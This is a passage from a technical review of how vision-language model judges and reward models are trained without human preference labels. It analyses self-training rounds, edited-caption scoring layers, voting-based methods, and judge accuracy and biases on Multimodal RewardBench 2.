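The first round achieved this with the least data, since 19% of the pairs passed the filter in that round, compared with 43% in the fourth. This may be because the first round taught the judge things that are quick to learn, such as following the output format and favoring the first answer less. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

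Scores on general and hallucination pairs rose in every round. The reasoning score peaked at 61.2% in the third round, then fell to 59.6%, which Lin and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. The drop amounts to about five pairs, so it could easily be chance. The correctness scores on Multimodal RewardBench went up and down between rounds.

Lin and colleagues used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop, so luck may have raised the final scores slightly. Even picking the luckiest of four equally good rounds would add only about one standard error, or less than 2 points on the macro average. That is far too little to explain a gain of 11 or 15 points, but enough to affect the near-tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-90B.

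To check whether the written reasons had also improved, Lin and colleagues compared early and late reasoning on 20 randomly chosen examples, without knowing which was which. They judged the later reasoning better in 11 examples (55%) and the earlier better in 2 (10%), with no clear winner in the other 7. If the two had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The reasoning probably did improve, but 20 examples are too few to show by how much, or on which kinds of request.

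The photograph of the red bus illustrates the change. In the first round, the judge missed the colour error. In the second, it mentioned both colours but did not say that one was wrong, and it preferred the correct description for being more detailed. In the third, it identified the blue bus as an error but also criticised the wrong description for being less informative.

### Why safety did not improve

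The safety score rose from 31.7% to 32.9%, which is still far below chance. Yasunaga and colleagues' results suggest that the bias pairs account for the low score. In their test, the untrained Llama-3.2-11B scored 50.4% on the meme pairs but only 20.9% on the bias pairs. If the trained judge also scored about 50% on the meme pairs, it judged about 16% of the bias pairs correctly. If Lin and colleagues' safety score covers the bias pairs alone, it judged 33% of them correctly. Either way, the judge usually preferred a guess about the person to the correct answer, "unclear".

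Lin and colleagues explain that they never asked the model to write biased or toxic answers, so the training pairs contained no examples of them. They left such content out deliberately because they believe that safety needs specialised methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and that generating harmful examples risks amplifying them.

This explanation may be right for the memes, but the results on the bias pairs may have a simpler cause. Detail alteration replaces one specific claim with another, and majority voting usually pairs one definite answer with another, so the judge has little chance to learn that declining to answer can be better. The judge's prompt also lists helpfulness, depth and detail as criteria, and "unclear" lacks these. If this is the cause, it could be fixed without toxic content by having the model write questions that can't be answered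 from the picture, with "unclear" as the chosen answer and a confident guess as the rejected one.

Model size may matter too. Llama-3.2-90B scored 52.0% on the bias pairs without training as a judge, 31 points above the 11B version. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that weak models can do worse than guessing on such tasks and that only stronger ones recover.

Li, Fan and colleagues left this category out of their comparisons because of the length effect described earlier. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, left out the safety tasks because the right answer is always "unclear". Those are good reasons to distrust a high score. But a low score still matters in practice, whatever its cause, because a model trained on this judge's verdicts would learn to guess people's wealth or occupation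 from their appearance.

### Why caption judgments got worse

The score in the general category stayed flat because accuracy fell on one source of its correctness pairs and rose on the other. On the 402 pairs of long captions for images from NoCaps, a captioning dataset, accuracy fell from 58% to 52%, a net loss of about 24 correct judgments. The other 221 pairs are answers to varied requests from VisIT-Bench, such as writing a fairy tale based on a painting. Accuracy on these rose from 54% to 64%, a net gain of about 22.

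With so few pairs, much of either change could be due to chance. But the final 52% on NoCaps is consistent with guessing, so this test gives no evidence that the trained judge can tell a correct long caption from an incorrect one. That is a poor result for a method in which much of the work goes into captions.

NoCaps takes its pictures from OpenImages, which has a wider variety of objects and scenes. Lin and colleagues suspect that their training images did not prepare the judge for that variety. They propose adding more diverse images, but have not tried this.

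Another explanation, also untested, is the kind of error involved. Yasunaga and colleagues told their annotators to look for major omissions as well as mistakes, so a caption could count as incorrect because it was too generic. A judge trained on altered details practices spotting false details but not noticing when important ones are missing. This would fit the large gain on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which involve invented content. Wrong labels in the training pairs could also be a cause.

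These explanations predict different results. If omissions are the problem, the trained judge should do worse on NoCaps pairs where the rejected caption leaves something out than on pairs where it states something false. If the images are the problem, it should do badly on both kinds of pair, and training on OpenImages pictures should help.

Lin and colleagues also suggest training several specialised judges and routing each request to the most suitable one. This could stop progress on one kind of request from undoing progress on another. But each judge would still need suitable training pairs, and the current method doesn't produce them for omissions or bias.

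### Replications and stronger base models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of these results, no later version with new results, and no published test of the method on a stronger base model. The ICLR listing adds no reviews or results. Other researchers cite the work in *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of assistance to visually impaired people.

The lack of a test on newer models matters because Llama-3.2-11B dates from 2024 and was a weak judge to begin with. Chen, Yao and colleagues tested several newer VLMs with no judge training on VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.9% and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 55.3%. These appear to be overall accuracies, so the comparable figure for the self-trained judge is 53.3%. After four rounds of self-training, the 11-billion-parameter judge was still slightly less accurate than a 2-billion-parameter model with no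 judge training. The prompts differed, but choosing a newer base model would have helped more than the training did.

The same study indicates how much training can still improve a stronger model. Chen, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned several VLMs on about 142,000 public preference pairs, after removing questions that overlapped with the benchmarks. The Multimodal RewardBench scores exclude safety.

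| Base model | VL-RewardBench before | After | Multimodal RewardBench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 39.9% | 72.6% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.3% | 70.1% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.8% | 75.9% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 77.2% | 65.7% | 65.4% |

Training on labelled pairs raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's score on VL-RewardBench by 33 points, about twice the gain from self-training for Llama-3.2-11B, which started at about the same level. This suggests that labelled pairs still have a considerable advantage, although some of the labelled data came from the same sources as the benchmark. The table also shows the imbalance that Lin and colleagues found, with large gains on VL-RewardBench and small ones on Multimodal RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-8B made no gain on Multimodal RewardBench.

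Li, Fan and colleagues provide the closest evidence that altered details can still teach a newer model something. They trained a scoring layer on Qwen3-VL-8B with captions from an existing dataset and altered copies of those captions. Its accuracy was 76.5% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, compared with 55.4% when they ranked the answers by the probability the untrained model assigned them. On the general pairs, accuracy fell from 45.9% to 42.5%, whereas Lin and colleagues' judge gained about 21 points on those pairs.

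In that experiment, the captions came from outside the model. If Qwen3-VL-8B wrote and altered its own captions, the unaltered ones would probably contain fewer mistakes than Llama-3.2-11B's, so fewer labels would be wrong. But as a stronger judge, it would also detect more of the altered details from the start, so it would have less to learn from them.

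## Other ways to train a judge without human preference labels

Lin and colleagues use a judge to filter pairs from the model it is based on, so the filter can miss mistakes that the two share. Other methods take their training signal from facts that a program has changed, outside checks on a model's answers, repeated votes or consistent verdicts. Of the four studies below, only *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* produces a reward model for text answers about images. The other three train a model that solves mathematics problems, a model that rates image quality and a judge of text.

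### Pairs made by editing captions

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues leave a VLM, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and train only a small scoring layer. The training pairs start from PixMo, a public collection of detailed image captions. The original caption is the chosen answer, and a program edits it to make the rejected one. In a set of 15,000 pairs, the edits were:

| Edit | Share of pairs |
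|---|---|
| Replace one colour, number, size or position word | 50% |
| Replace every such word | 15% |
| Replace the end with the end of another image's caption | 17% |
| Reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them | 10% |
| Use another image's caption | 8% |

For example, if a caption mentions a red fence, the program changes the fence to blue in the edited copy. It uses no model, and one processor core can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. The program usually edits the chosen caption itself, which avoids the wrong labels that Lin and colleagues' method can produce by altering a separate answer.

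Edits to the same caption matter because captions of other images are too easy to reject. A model trained only on pairs where the wrong caption came from another image got 99% of those pairs right, because it only had to learn whether a caption fitted the topic of the image. But it scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model.

Li, Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified case. Suppose a share *η* of the original captions is correct, and each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse. If Δ is the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect versions, the average loss is

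$$L = -\eta \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\eta)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest at

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90% of the captions are correct, the best score gap is about 2.2. The gap is positive whenever more than half are correct, so training can work even with many flawed captions. If the captions describe other images, the chosen and rejected answers are equally likely to be correct, and the best score depends only on the topic.

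The pairs must also not reveal whether a human or a model wrote each answer. When Li, Fan and colleagues used PixMo captions as chosen answers and a VLM's own captions as rejected ones, the scoring layer reached 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers. Editing the VLM's own captions gave 68.9%, about the same as editing PixMo captions, so the method may not need human-written captions.

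### How the scoring layer gets its input

A VLM processes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 64 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The scoring layer can read the output of any of them. It averages the internal representations *h*ₜ of the words in the answer *y* and multiplies the average by a list of trained weights *w*:

$$s = w^\top \left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t\right)$$

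For the smallest model, *w* has only 2,048 numbers. Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so human-checked labels did influence the result. The best layer was 4 below the top for the 2B model, 6 below for the 4B model, and 12 below for the 8B and 32B models.

With the 4B model, reading from the chosen layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points on the Multimodal RewardBench categories used to choose the layer. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used for that, the gain was only 2.1 points, small enough to be due to chance.

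The 32B version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, although GPT-5 and the best trained models score above 80%. Its score on the general pairs was 47.5%, no better than guessing. The unchanged 32B model, prompted as an ordinary judge, averaged 64.6% on the four tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2, while the scoring layer averaged 59.9%. The layer's main advantage is speed, since it generates no text and needs only one pass through each answer.

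### Learning from a model's own mistakes

The scoring layer was good at spotting planted errors. It ranked a caption above a copy with one changed detail at least 93% of the time. But it was no help in choosing among 16 captions that a VLM had written for the same image. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore added a further round of training on the VLM's real mistakes:

1. VLMs with 2 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 16 answers to 1,000 captioning requests and 1,000 mathematics and exam questions.
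2. A program, the verifier, checked the captions for invented objects and compared the other answers with the known ones.
3. The researchers paired right and wrong answers to the same request, which gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from the mathematics and exam questions.
4. They trained the scoring layer on these pairs.

For captions, the verifier was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a measure from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program finds the words in a caption that name objects on a fixed list. It then checks them against the objects that people marked in the image or mentioned in their own captions. The version used here is

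$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

so a lower value is better. The table gives the average over two sets of captioning requests and two VLMs.

| How the caption was chosen | CHAIR |
|---|---|
| The VLM's default caption, with no selection | 37.1% |
| Best of 16, by the 8B scoring layer trained on edits | 39.6% |
| Best of 16, by the 2B scoring layer trained on verified pairs | 32.0% |
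| Best of 16, by CHAIR itself | 7.6% |

Training on verified pairs reduced CHAIR by 5.1 points compared with the default caption (95% range 3.1 to 7.1), but the training pairs came from the same pools of captions as the test. When the researchers held one set of captioning requests out of training and tested on it, the reduction was 4.1 points, which is better evidence. Even the 5.1-point reduction is only about a sixth of what perfect selection would achieve.

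CHAIR also supplied the training labels for captions, so the researchers trained and tested the layer on the same measure. CHAIR does not count wrong colours, omissions or objects outside its list, and a vaguer caption can score better by naming fewer things.

Better selection did not clearly lead to better training either. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the 2B VLM itself on preference pairs made from its own answers. With verified pairs, CHAIR fell from 44.6% to 41.4%, but with randomly labelled pairs it fell to 41.2%.

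### What this implies about benchmark accuracy

The new scoring layer chose better captions, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. On the hallucination pairs, where one might expect a gain, it fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. Li, Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that the layer scored lower on every reward benchmark, but their detailed results include exceptions. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, it scored 53.9%, up from 53.3%. A 4B version trained first on edits and then on verified pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point more than with edits alone.

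The score probably drops because the two tasks require different comparisons. VL-RewardBench uses errors in other models' answers, many of which resemble the edits. In best-of-N selection, all the captions come from one VLM and tend to share its style and mistakes. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can pick the best of a particular model's answers, and developers should test that directly.

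An overall score can also hide differences within the benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scoring layers on separate parts of the edited captions. The layers were 59.7% and 60.3% accurate on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% accurate on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench.

Benchmark accuracy is still useful. The VL-RewardBench study found a correlation above 0.9 between judges' scores on the benchmark and the accuracy of the answers they selected on exam questions. CHAIR is also much narrower than the benchmark, so a better CHAIR score doesn't mean the new layer is the better reward model overall.

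### Votes combined with a frozen judge

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, train a model that answers questions, not a judge. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the questions are mathematics problems with diagrams. It writes eight solutions to each problem, and the reward for a solution starts as the share of the eight that reach the same answer. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each solution from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the answer, 30% on the reasoning and 20% on the use of the image. This score *s* becomes a multiplier for the reward:

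$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

With these settings, *g* ranges only from about 0.94 to 1.03. Suppose four of eight solutions reach the same wrong answer and three reach the right one. Even if the judge gives the wrong solutions 0 and the right ones 1, the wrong ones each earn 0.47 (0.5 × 0.94) and the right ones 0.39 (0.375 × 1.03). With eight solutions, the judge can never reverse a difference in votes. It can only rank answers with equal votes, or solutions that reach the same answer. This limits both the harm from a bad judge and the benefit of an accurate one.

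Training on Geometry3K without its answers raised the model's average accuracy on five tests from 34.6% to 37.9%. Majority voting alone gave 35.4%, and training on the true answers gave 37.7%. With two other sets of questions, training on the true answers gave better results, by 0.5 and 0.7 points. The largest gain was on MathVision, from 25.0% to 30.9%, but Wu, Shi and colleagues used a version with 304 problems, so the gain is about 18 more correct answers.

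The model also produced a narrower range of solutions. Before training, at least one of ten attempts was right on 57% of the problems in two tests. This fell to 54% after training, and to 48% with majority voting alone.

When most solutions agree on a wrong answer and the judge also scores it highly, the reward reinforces the error. In one such failure, the model had to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners divide each side of a square with 9-foot sides in the ratio 1:2. The correct area is 45 square feet, but the model answered 36 both before and after training.

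The frozen judge helps less as the model improves. On a sample of problems, the answer it scored highest was right 40.2% of the time before training, compared with 36.3% for the most frequent answer. After training, the figures were 50.3% and 48.6%. Wu, Shi and colleagues identify the judge's fixed ability as the main limit and suggest updating the judge during training. But a judge updated alongside the model it scores could gradually start approving that model's mistakes.

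*Beyond Majority Vote* also combines votes with a frozen judge, but that judge is first trained on human-labelled examples from other datasets. Only the new questions are unlabelled.

### Repeated votes on image quality

Image-quality assessment measures how good a picture looks, for example whether it is blurred, noisy or badly compressed. *Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment via Voting and Ranking* (Wen, Zhi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces EvoQuality, a method that trains a VLM for this task using the model's own votes.

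In each of two rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B compares 20,000 pairs of images. It judges every pair 32 times, with the images in random order, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The model then rates each image on its own, from 1 to 5, again 32 times. A formula converts each rating into a probability *p* that the image is better than the one it was paired with, and the reward is

$$r = \sqrt{p^*p} + \sqrt{(1-p^*)(1-p)}$$

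where *p*\* is 1 if the votes favoured the image, 0 if they favoured the other one and 0.5 for a tie. If the votes favoured the image, a rating that implies *p* = 0.9 earns 0.95, and one that implies *p* = 0.1 earns 0.32. GRPO then makes ratings that agree with the votes more probable, so the model learns to give single scores that match its own comparisons.

Wen and colleagues took the photographs from KonIQ, a dataset with human quality ratings, and discarded the ratings. In the second round, they added artificially distorted images and compared different versions of the same photograph.

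The test measured the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation over eight datasets rose from 0.615 to 0.751 after one round and 0.770 after two. That is a total gain of 25%. The abstract reports 31.8%, which seems to be the average of the percentage gains on the separate datasets. Most of the second-round gain came from datasets of artificially distorted images, which resemble the images added in that round.

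EvoQuality compares well with training on human ratings, especially on unfamiliar images. It averaged 0.762 on the seven datasets other than KonIQ, while the best VLM trained on KonIQ's ratings averaged 0.704. That VLM did better on KonIQ itself, scoring 0.928 to EvoQuality's 0.835. When the supervised models were trained on three datasets, the best of them beat EvoQuality on the remaining five, 0.748 to 0.727. EvoQuality may be most useful as an addition to human ratings, since running it on VisualQuality-R1, a supervised model, raised that model's average from 0.722 to 0.768.

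Wen and colleagues point out that the method needs a lot of computing and a pool of images similar to those it will rate. Repeated voting can also reinforce consistent mistakes, as it seems to have done for some judges on VL-RewardBench.

### Consistent verdicts and critiques

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train judges in *ConsistRM*, but all their base models and benchmarks are text-only, so the results are not evidence about judging images.

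The judge compares each pair of answers eight times, writing a critique before each verdict. A verdict counts as −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The training label combines the average of the current verdicts with the average of the labels that the pair received earlier in training:

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(s_{\text{current}} + s_{\text{earlier}})$$

If the current average is −0.2 and the earlier one is +0.5, the sum is positive, so the label still favours the second answer. Adding the earlier average keeps one unusual set of verdicts from reversing the label. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Critiques most similar in meaning to the others earn an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches.

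With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels and 71.7% for majority voting. Without the earlier labels, accuracy was 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. Position bias also fell. Averaged over two benchmarks, the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels.

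Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation. Human labels did not supply the reward, but the researchers used them to select hard training pairs. They started with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, and removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, which left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. Without labels, they could have dropped all unanimous pairs, but they would also have lost those on which the judge was unanimously wrong.

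With images, a VLM that misread a sign the same way every time could earn both parts of the reward.

### What "without human labels" means in each case

| Method | What it trains | Human-made information it uses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions | Scalar reward model | Captions, and benchmark labels to choose the layer | Edits differ from a VLM's real mistakes |
| Verified answers | Scalar reward model | Object labels and known answers, as well as the above | A program must be able to check the answer |
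| Votes with a frozen judge | Answering model | Questions without their answers | The judge can share the majority's mistake |
| EvoQuality | Image-quality scorer | Photographs without their ratings | Votes strengthen consistent preferences |
| ConsistRM | Judge of text | Answer pairs, and preference labels to remove easy ones | Consistent mistakes earn a reward |

Strictly speaking, only EvoQuality and the method of Wu, Shi and colleagues train without labels for their tasks, and even these two start from a VLM trained on human-made data.

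The methods also differ in whether the training signal can contradict the model. The label on an edited caption comes from how the program made the pair, so a VLM that misreads the image cannot reverse it. A verifier can also contradict the VLM, and it does so on mistakes the VLM actually makes. Votes and consistency rewards depend on the model's own judgments, so they can remove random errors but not a mistake the model makes most of the time. A frozen judge helps only when its mistakes differ from those of the model it scores, which is less likely when it is a copy of that model.

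## Judging generated images and mixed text-and-image answers

A judge can check each claim in a text answer about a photograph against the photograph, but it can check a generated picture only against the request. Many different pictures can satisfy one request, so the judge must also consider how they look. A picture can include everything the user asked for and still show a hand with six fingers. For an edited picture, the judge must compare the result with the original and notice unrequested changes. For an illustrated story, it must check that the characters stay recognisable and that the text fits the pictures.

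The broadest test of these abilities is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025. It has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks, with answers from 23 models and agents (here, language models that write code and call image tools).

| Task | What the judge compares | Why people rejected one answer in an example |
|---|---|---|
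| Text-to-image | Two pictures made from one description | It did not show a railway underpass |
| Image editing | Two edits of the same one to three pictures | Important text was missing |
| Interleaved generation | Two answers that mix text and pictures | A cat barely changed from picture to picture |
| Multimodal reasoning | Two solutions to a visual problem, with or without drawings | It left out the third image |

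### How Hu and colleagues chose the pairs

For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing easy pairs. Nine VLMs judged every pair in both orders: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of its 18 verdicts (17 or 18) agreed.

Unlike the VL-RewardBench filter, this one ran before anyone had labelled the pairs, so it removed pairs on which all nine judges agreed, whether they were right or wrong. The benchmark therefore can't reveal mistakes that all nine share.

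Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared the two answers in each remaining pair. They rated each answer on points such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality before giving an overall preference on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings differed widely, averaged near the middle of the scale or produced a tied vote. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained, and the annotators agreed on these 95.6% of the time, not counting ties.

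The best judge averages 76.3%, but the gap between this and the human figure exaggerates how far judges are behind people. One filter removed pairs that people disagreed on, and another removed pairs that judges found easy. Without these filters, people would agree less often and judges would probably be right more often.

The reasoning problems have known answers, so the annotators checked solutions individually instead of comparing them in pairs. Each chosen solution has the right answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. In 676 pairs, the rejected solution has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the right answer, but all three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. This task did not use the nine-judge filter.

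### Scores on the four tasks

The table gives accuracy as of January 2026, when Hu and colleagues revised the paper. They prompted each model to act as a judge and counted its verdicts with the two responses in both orders.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
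| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

With 1,000 pairs per task, a difference of less than about three points in one column could be due to chance. Many older benchmarks use GPT-4o to grade answers, but Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. On the reasoning pairs, its score is close to what guessing would give.

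The difficulty also varies within a task. Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged 84.6% of the edits that add or change text, but only 68.5% of those that combine several pictures. Misspelled or missing words are probably easier to spot than a face that has changed slightly between the original and the edit. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), another benchmark for edited images, also reports that it was harder for judges to assess whether an edit had preserved the rest of the picture than whether it had followed the instruction.

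### Whether the filter favours Gemini 3 Pro

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped filter the pairs, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Gemini 3 Pro was probably added late, since the abstract of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* in the conference proceedings lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top judges.

This could give Gemini 3 Pro a small advantage. Suppose GPT-5 prefers the worse picture in both orders and the other eight judges choose the better one. Only 16 of the 18 verdicts then agree, so the pair stays in the benchmark and lowers GPT-5's score. If Gemini 3 Pro is the only model to make a mistake, all 18 verdicts agree and the pair is removed. The filter also keeps pairs that only GPT-5 gets right and drops pairs that only Gemini 3 Pro gets right. But a judge that disagrees with all the others is probably wrong more often than right, so the filter should still favor Gemini 3 Pro.

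However, the filter can't explain most of the lead. Gemini 3 Pro is 1.1 to 3.9 points ahead of GPT-5 on the three filtered tasks and 9.3 points ahead on reasoning, which had no such filter. A judge also doesn't score well just because it took no part in the filtering. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 on two of the filtered tasks. It scored 67.5% on text-to-image and 68.5% on editing, lower than GPT-5 on both.

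Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on reasoning comes almost entirely from pairs in which at least one solution contains pictures. When both solutions are text only, Gemini 3 Pro judges about 80% of the pairs correctly and GPT-5 about 79%. Roughly half of the lead comes from the 353 pairs in which both solutions contain pictures, and the other half from 153 pairs in which a text-only solution is better than one with pictures. GPT-5 may also have done worse because it wrote some of the solutions and could have accepted its own mistakes, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote none.

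### The pull towards answers with pictures

In 297 of the reasoning pairs, only one solution contains pictures. The table combines Hu and colleagues' results for wrong answers and faulty reasoning, weighted by the number of pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy when the solution with pictures is better (144 pairs) | Accuracy when the text-only solution is better (153 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 70% |
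| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43% | 43% |

Chance can't explain a gap of 49 points for GPT-5, even with so few pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the weakest judges, shows no bias towards answers with images, although Hu and colleagues write that all the judges have a strong one. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is about 16 points over all the mixed pairs. The 17.9 points they report for it matches only the pairs about faulty reasoning.

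An overall score hides this bias because the two groups are almost equal in size. GPT-4.1 chooses the solution with pictures in most of the 297 pairs, but its accuracy of about 48% looks like guessing.

The cause of the judges' preference for solutions with drawings is uncertain. The preference resembles informativeness bias, since drawings make a solution seem to offer more. But the drawings probably come mainly from agents, whose solutions may also be longer or more detailed than those of a model answering directly. Removing the drawings and having the judges evaluate the same solutions again would help separate these explanations. Until then, anyone using such a judge as a reward should expect the trained model to add pictures whether or not they help.

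### Two outputs of the same model

In the three generation tasks, slightly more than half of the pairs contain two outputs from the same model. All the leading judges did worse on these pairs than on pairs from different models.

| Judge and task | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, text-to-image | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5, text-to-image | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, text-to-image | 59.1% | 71.0% |
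| GPT-5, editing | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5, interleaved | 69.4% | 82.1% |

Two pictures from one model may differ only in a detail, without the clear differences in ability and style often found between models. The lower figures matter more for best-of-N selection and training, where all candidates come from one model, although the overall scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results.

On the reasoning task, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on pairs from the same model (70.5%) than on pairs from different models (65.4%). This may be because pairs from different models more often contain one solution with pictures and one without.

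Asking a judge the same question several times improves its accuracy only slightly. Hu and colleagues took the majority of up to nine verdicts on each of 300 pairs per task. Nine votes raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models by about one point. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%. The Qwen3-VL models did not improve. If the nine votes were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so the judges seem mostly to repeat the same mistakes.

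### Why preference models age

Before prompted VLMs became common judges of generated pictures, developers used smaller scoring models. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture and the request into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are also trained on people's choices between generated pictures. HPSv3, EditReward and UnifiedReward are newer preference models built on larger VLMs.

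Hu and colleagues also tested these models. For editing, they used only requests with a single input image, because EditReward was not trained to handle more than one.

| Model | Type | Text-to-image | Single-image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity to the request | 51.0% | – |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% | – |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% | – |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% | – |
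| UnifiedReward | Preference model | 59.8% | – |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% | – |
| EditReward | Preference model | – | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted judge | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompted judge | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 70.5% | 74.3% |

Preference training clearly helps. EditReward and UnifiedReward both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each scored 9.4 points higher than that model did as a prompted judge. But a larger and newer VLM with no such training does as well or better. UnifiedReward gained little on text-only solutions to reasoning problems, scoring 55.1% against 53.7% for its base model and 83.8% for GPT-5.

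Hu and colleagues suggest that the older preference models do badly because they learned from pictures from much weaker generators. Kan and colleagues found support for this when they compared judges on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and on GenAI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark with pictures from older generators. Because some GenAI-Bench labels were wrong, three experts relabelled the pairs, and the researchers made a verified subset of the pairs where all three agreed with the original label.

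| Judge | GenAI-Bench | Verified subset | *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.0% | 79.2% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 78.1% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 67.5% |

The two small preference models from 2023 beat both general-purpose VLMs on the older images but trail them by 10 to 16 points on the newer ones. A harder benchmark would lower every score, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

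A likely reason is that weak generators often produce ugly or distorted pictures, so a model that learns to prefer the better-looking one will usually agree with people. When both pictures look good, the choice depends more on whether a picture has the right number of people or correctly spelled text. But better generators may not be the only cause, because the requests have also changed, and many in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* need reasoning or knowledge of the world.

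One remedy is to keep collecting votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing pictures from more than 100 generators. But the model does not explicitly check whether a picture follows the request, so the researchers add one score for the requested content and another that penalises unwanted additions.

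*HPSv3++* (2026) updates the preference model HPSv3 with new preferences between pictures from stronger generators. New training can overwrite what HPSv3 learned earlier, so the method restricts each update to directions that should have little effect on that learning. The model also accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has progressed, because the pictures it scores change as the generator trains.

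### Judges that write their own criteria

Another approach is to train a judge to decide what matters in each request before it looks for differences. RubricRM, the judge by Kan and colleagues, first writes a list of criteria with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1. It then gives each picture a score *s*ᵢ from 0 to 4 on every criterion and prefers the picture with the higher total:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

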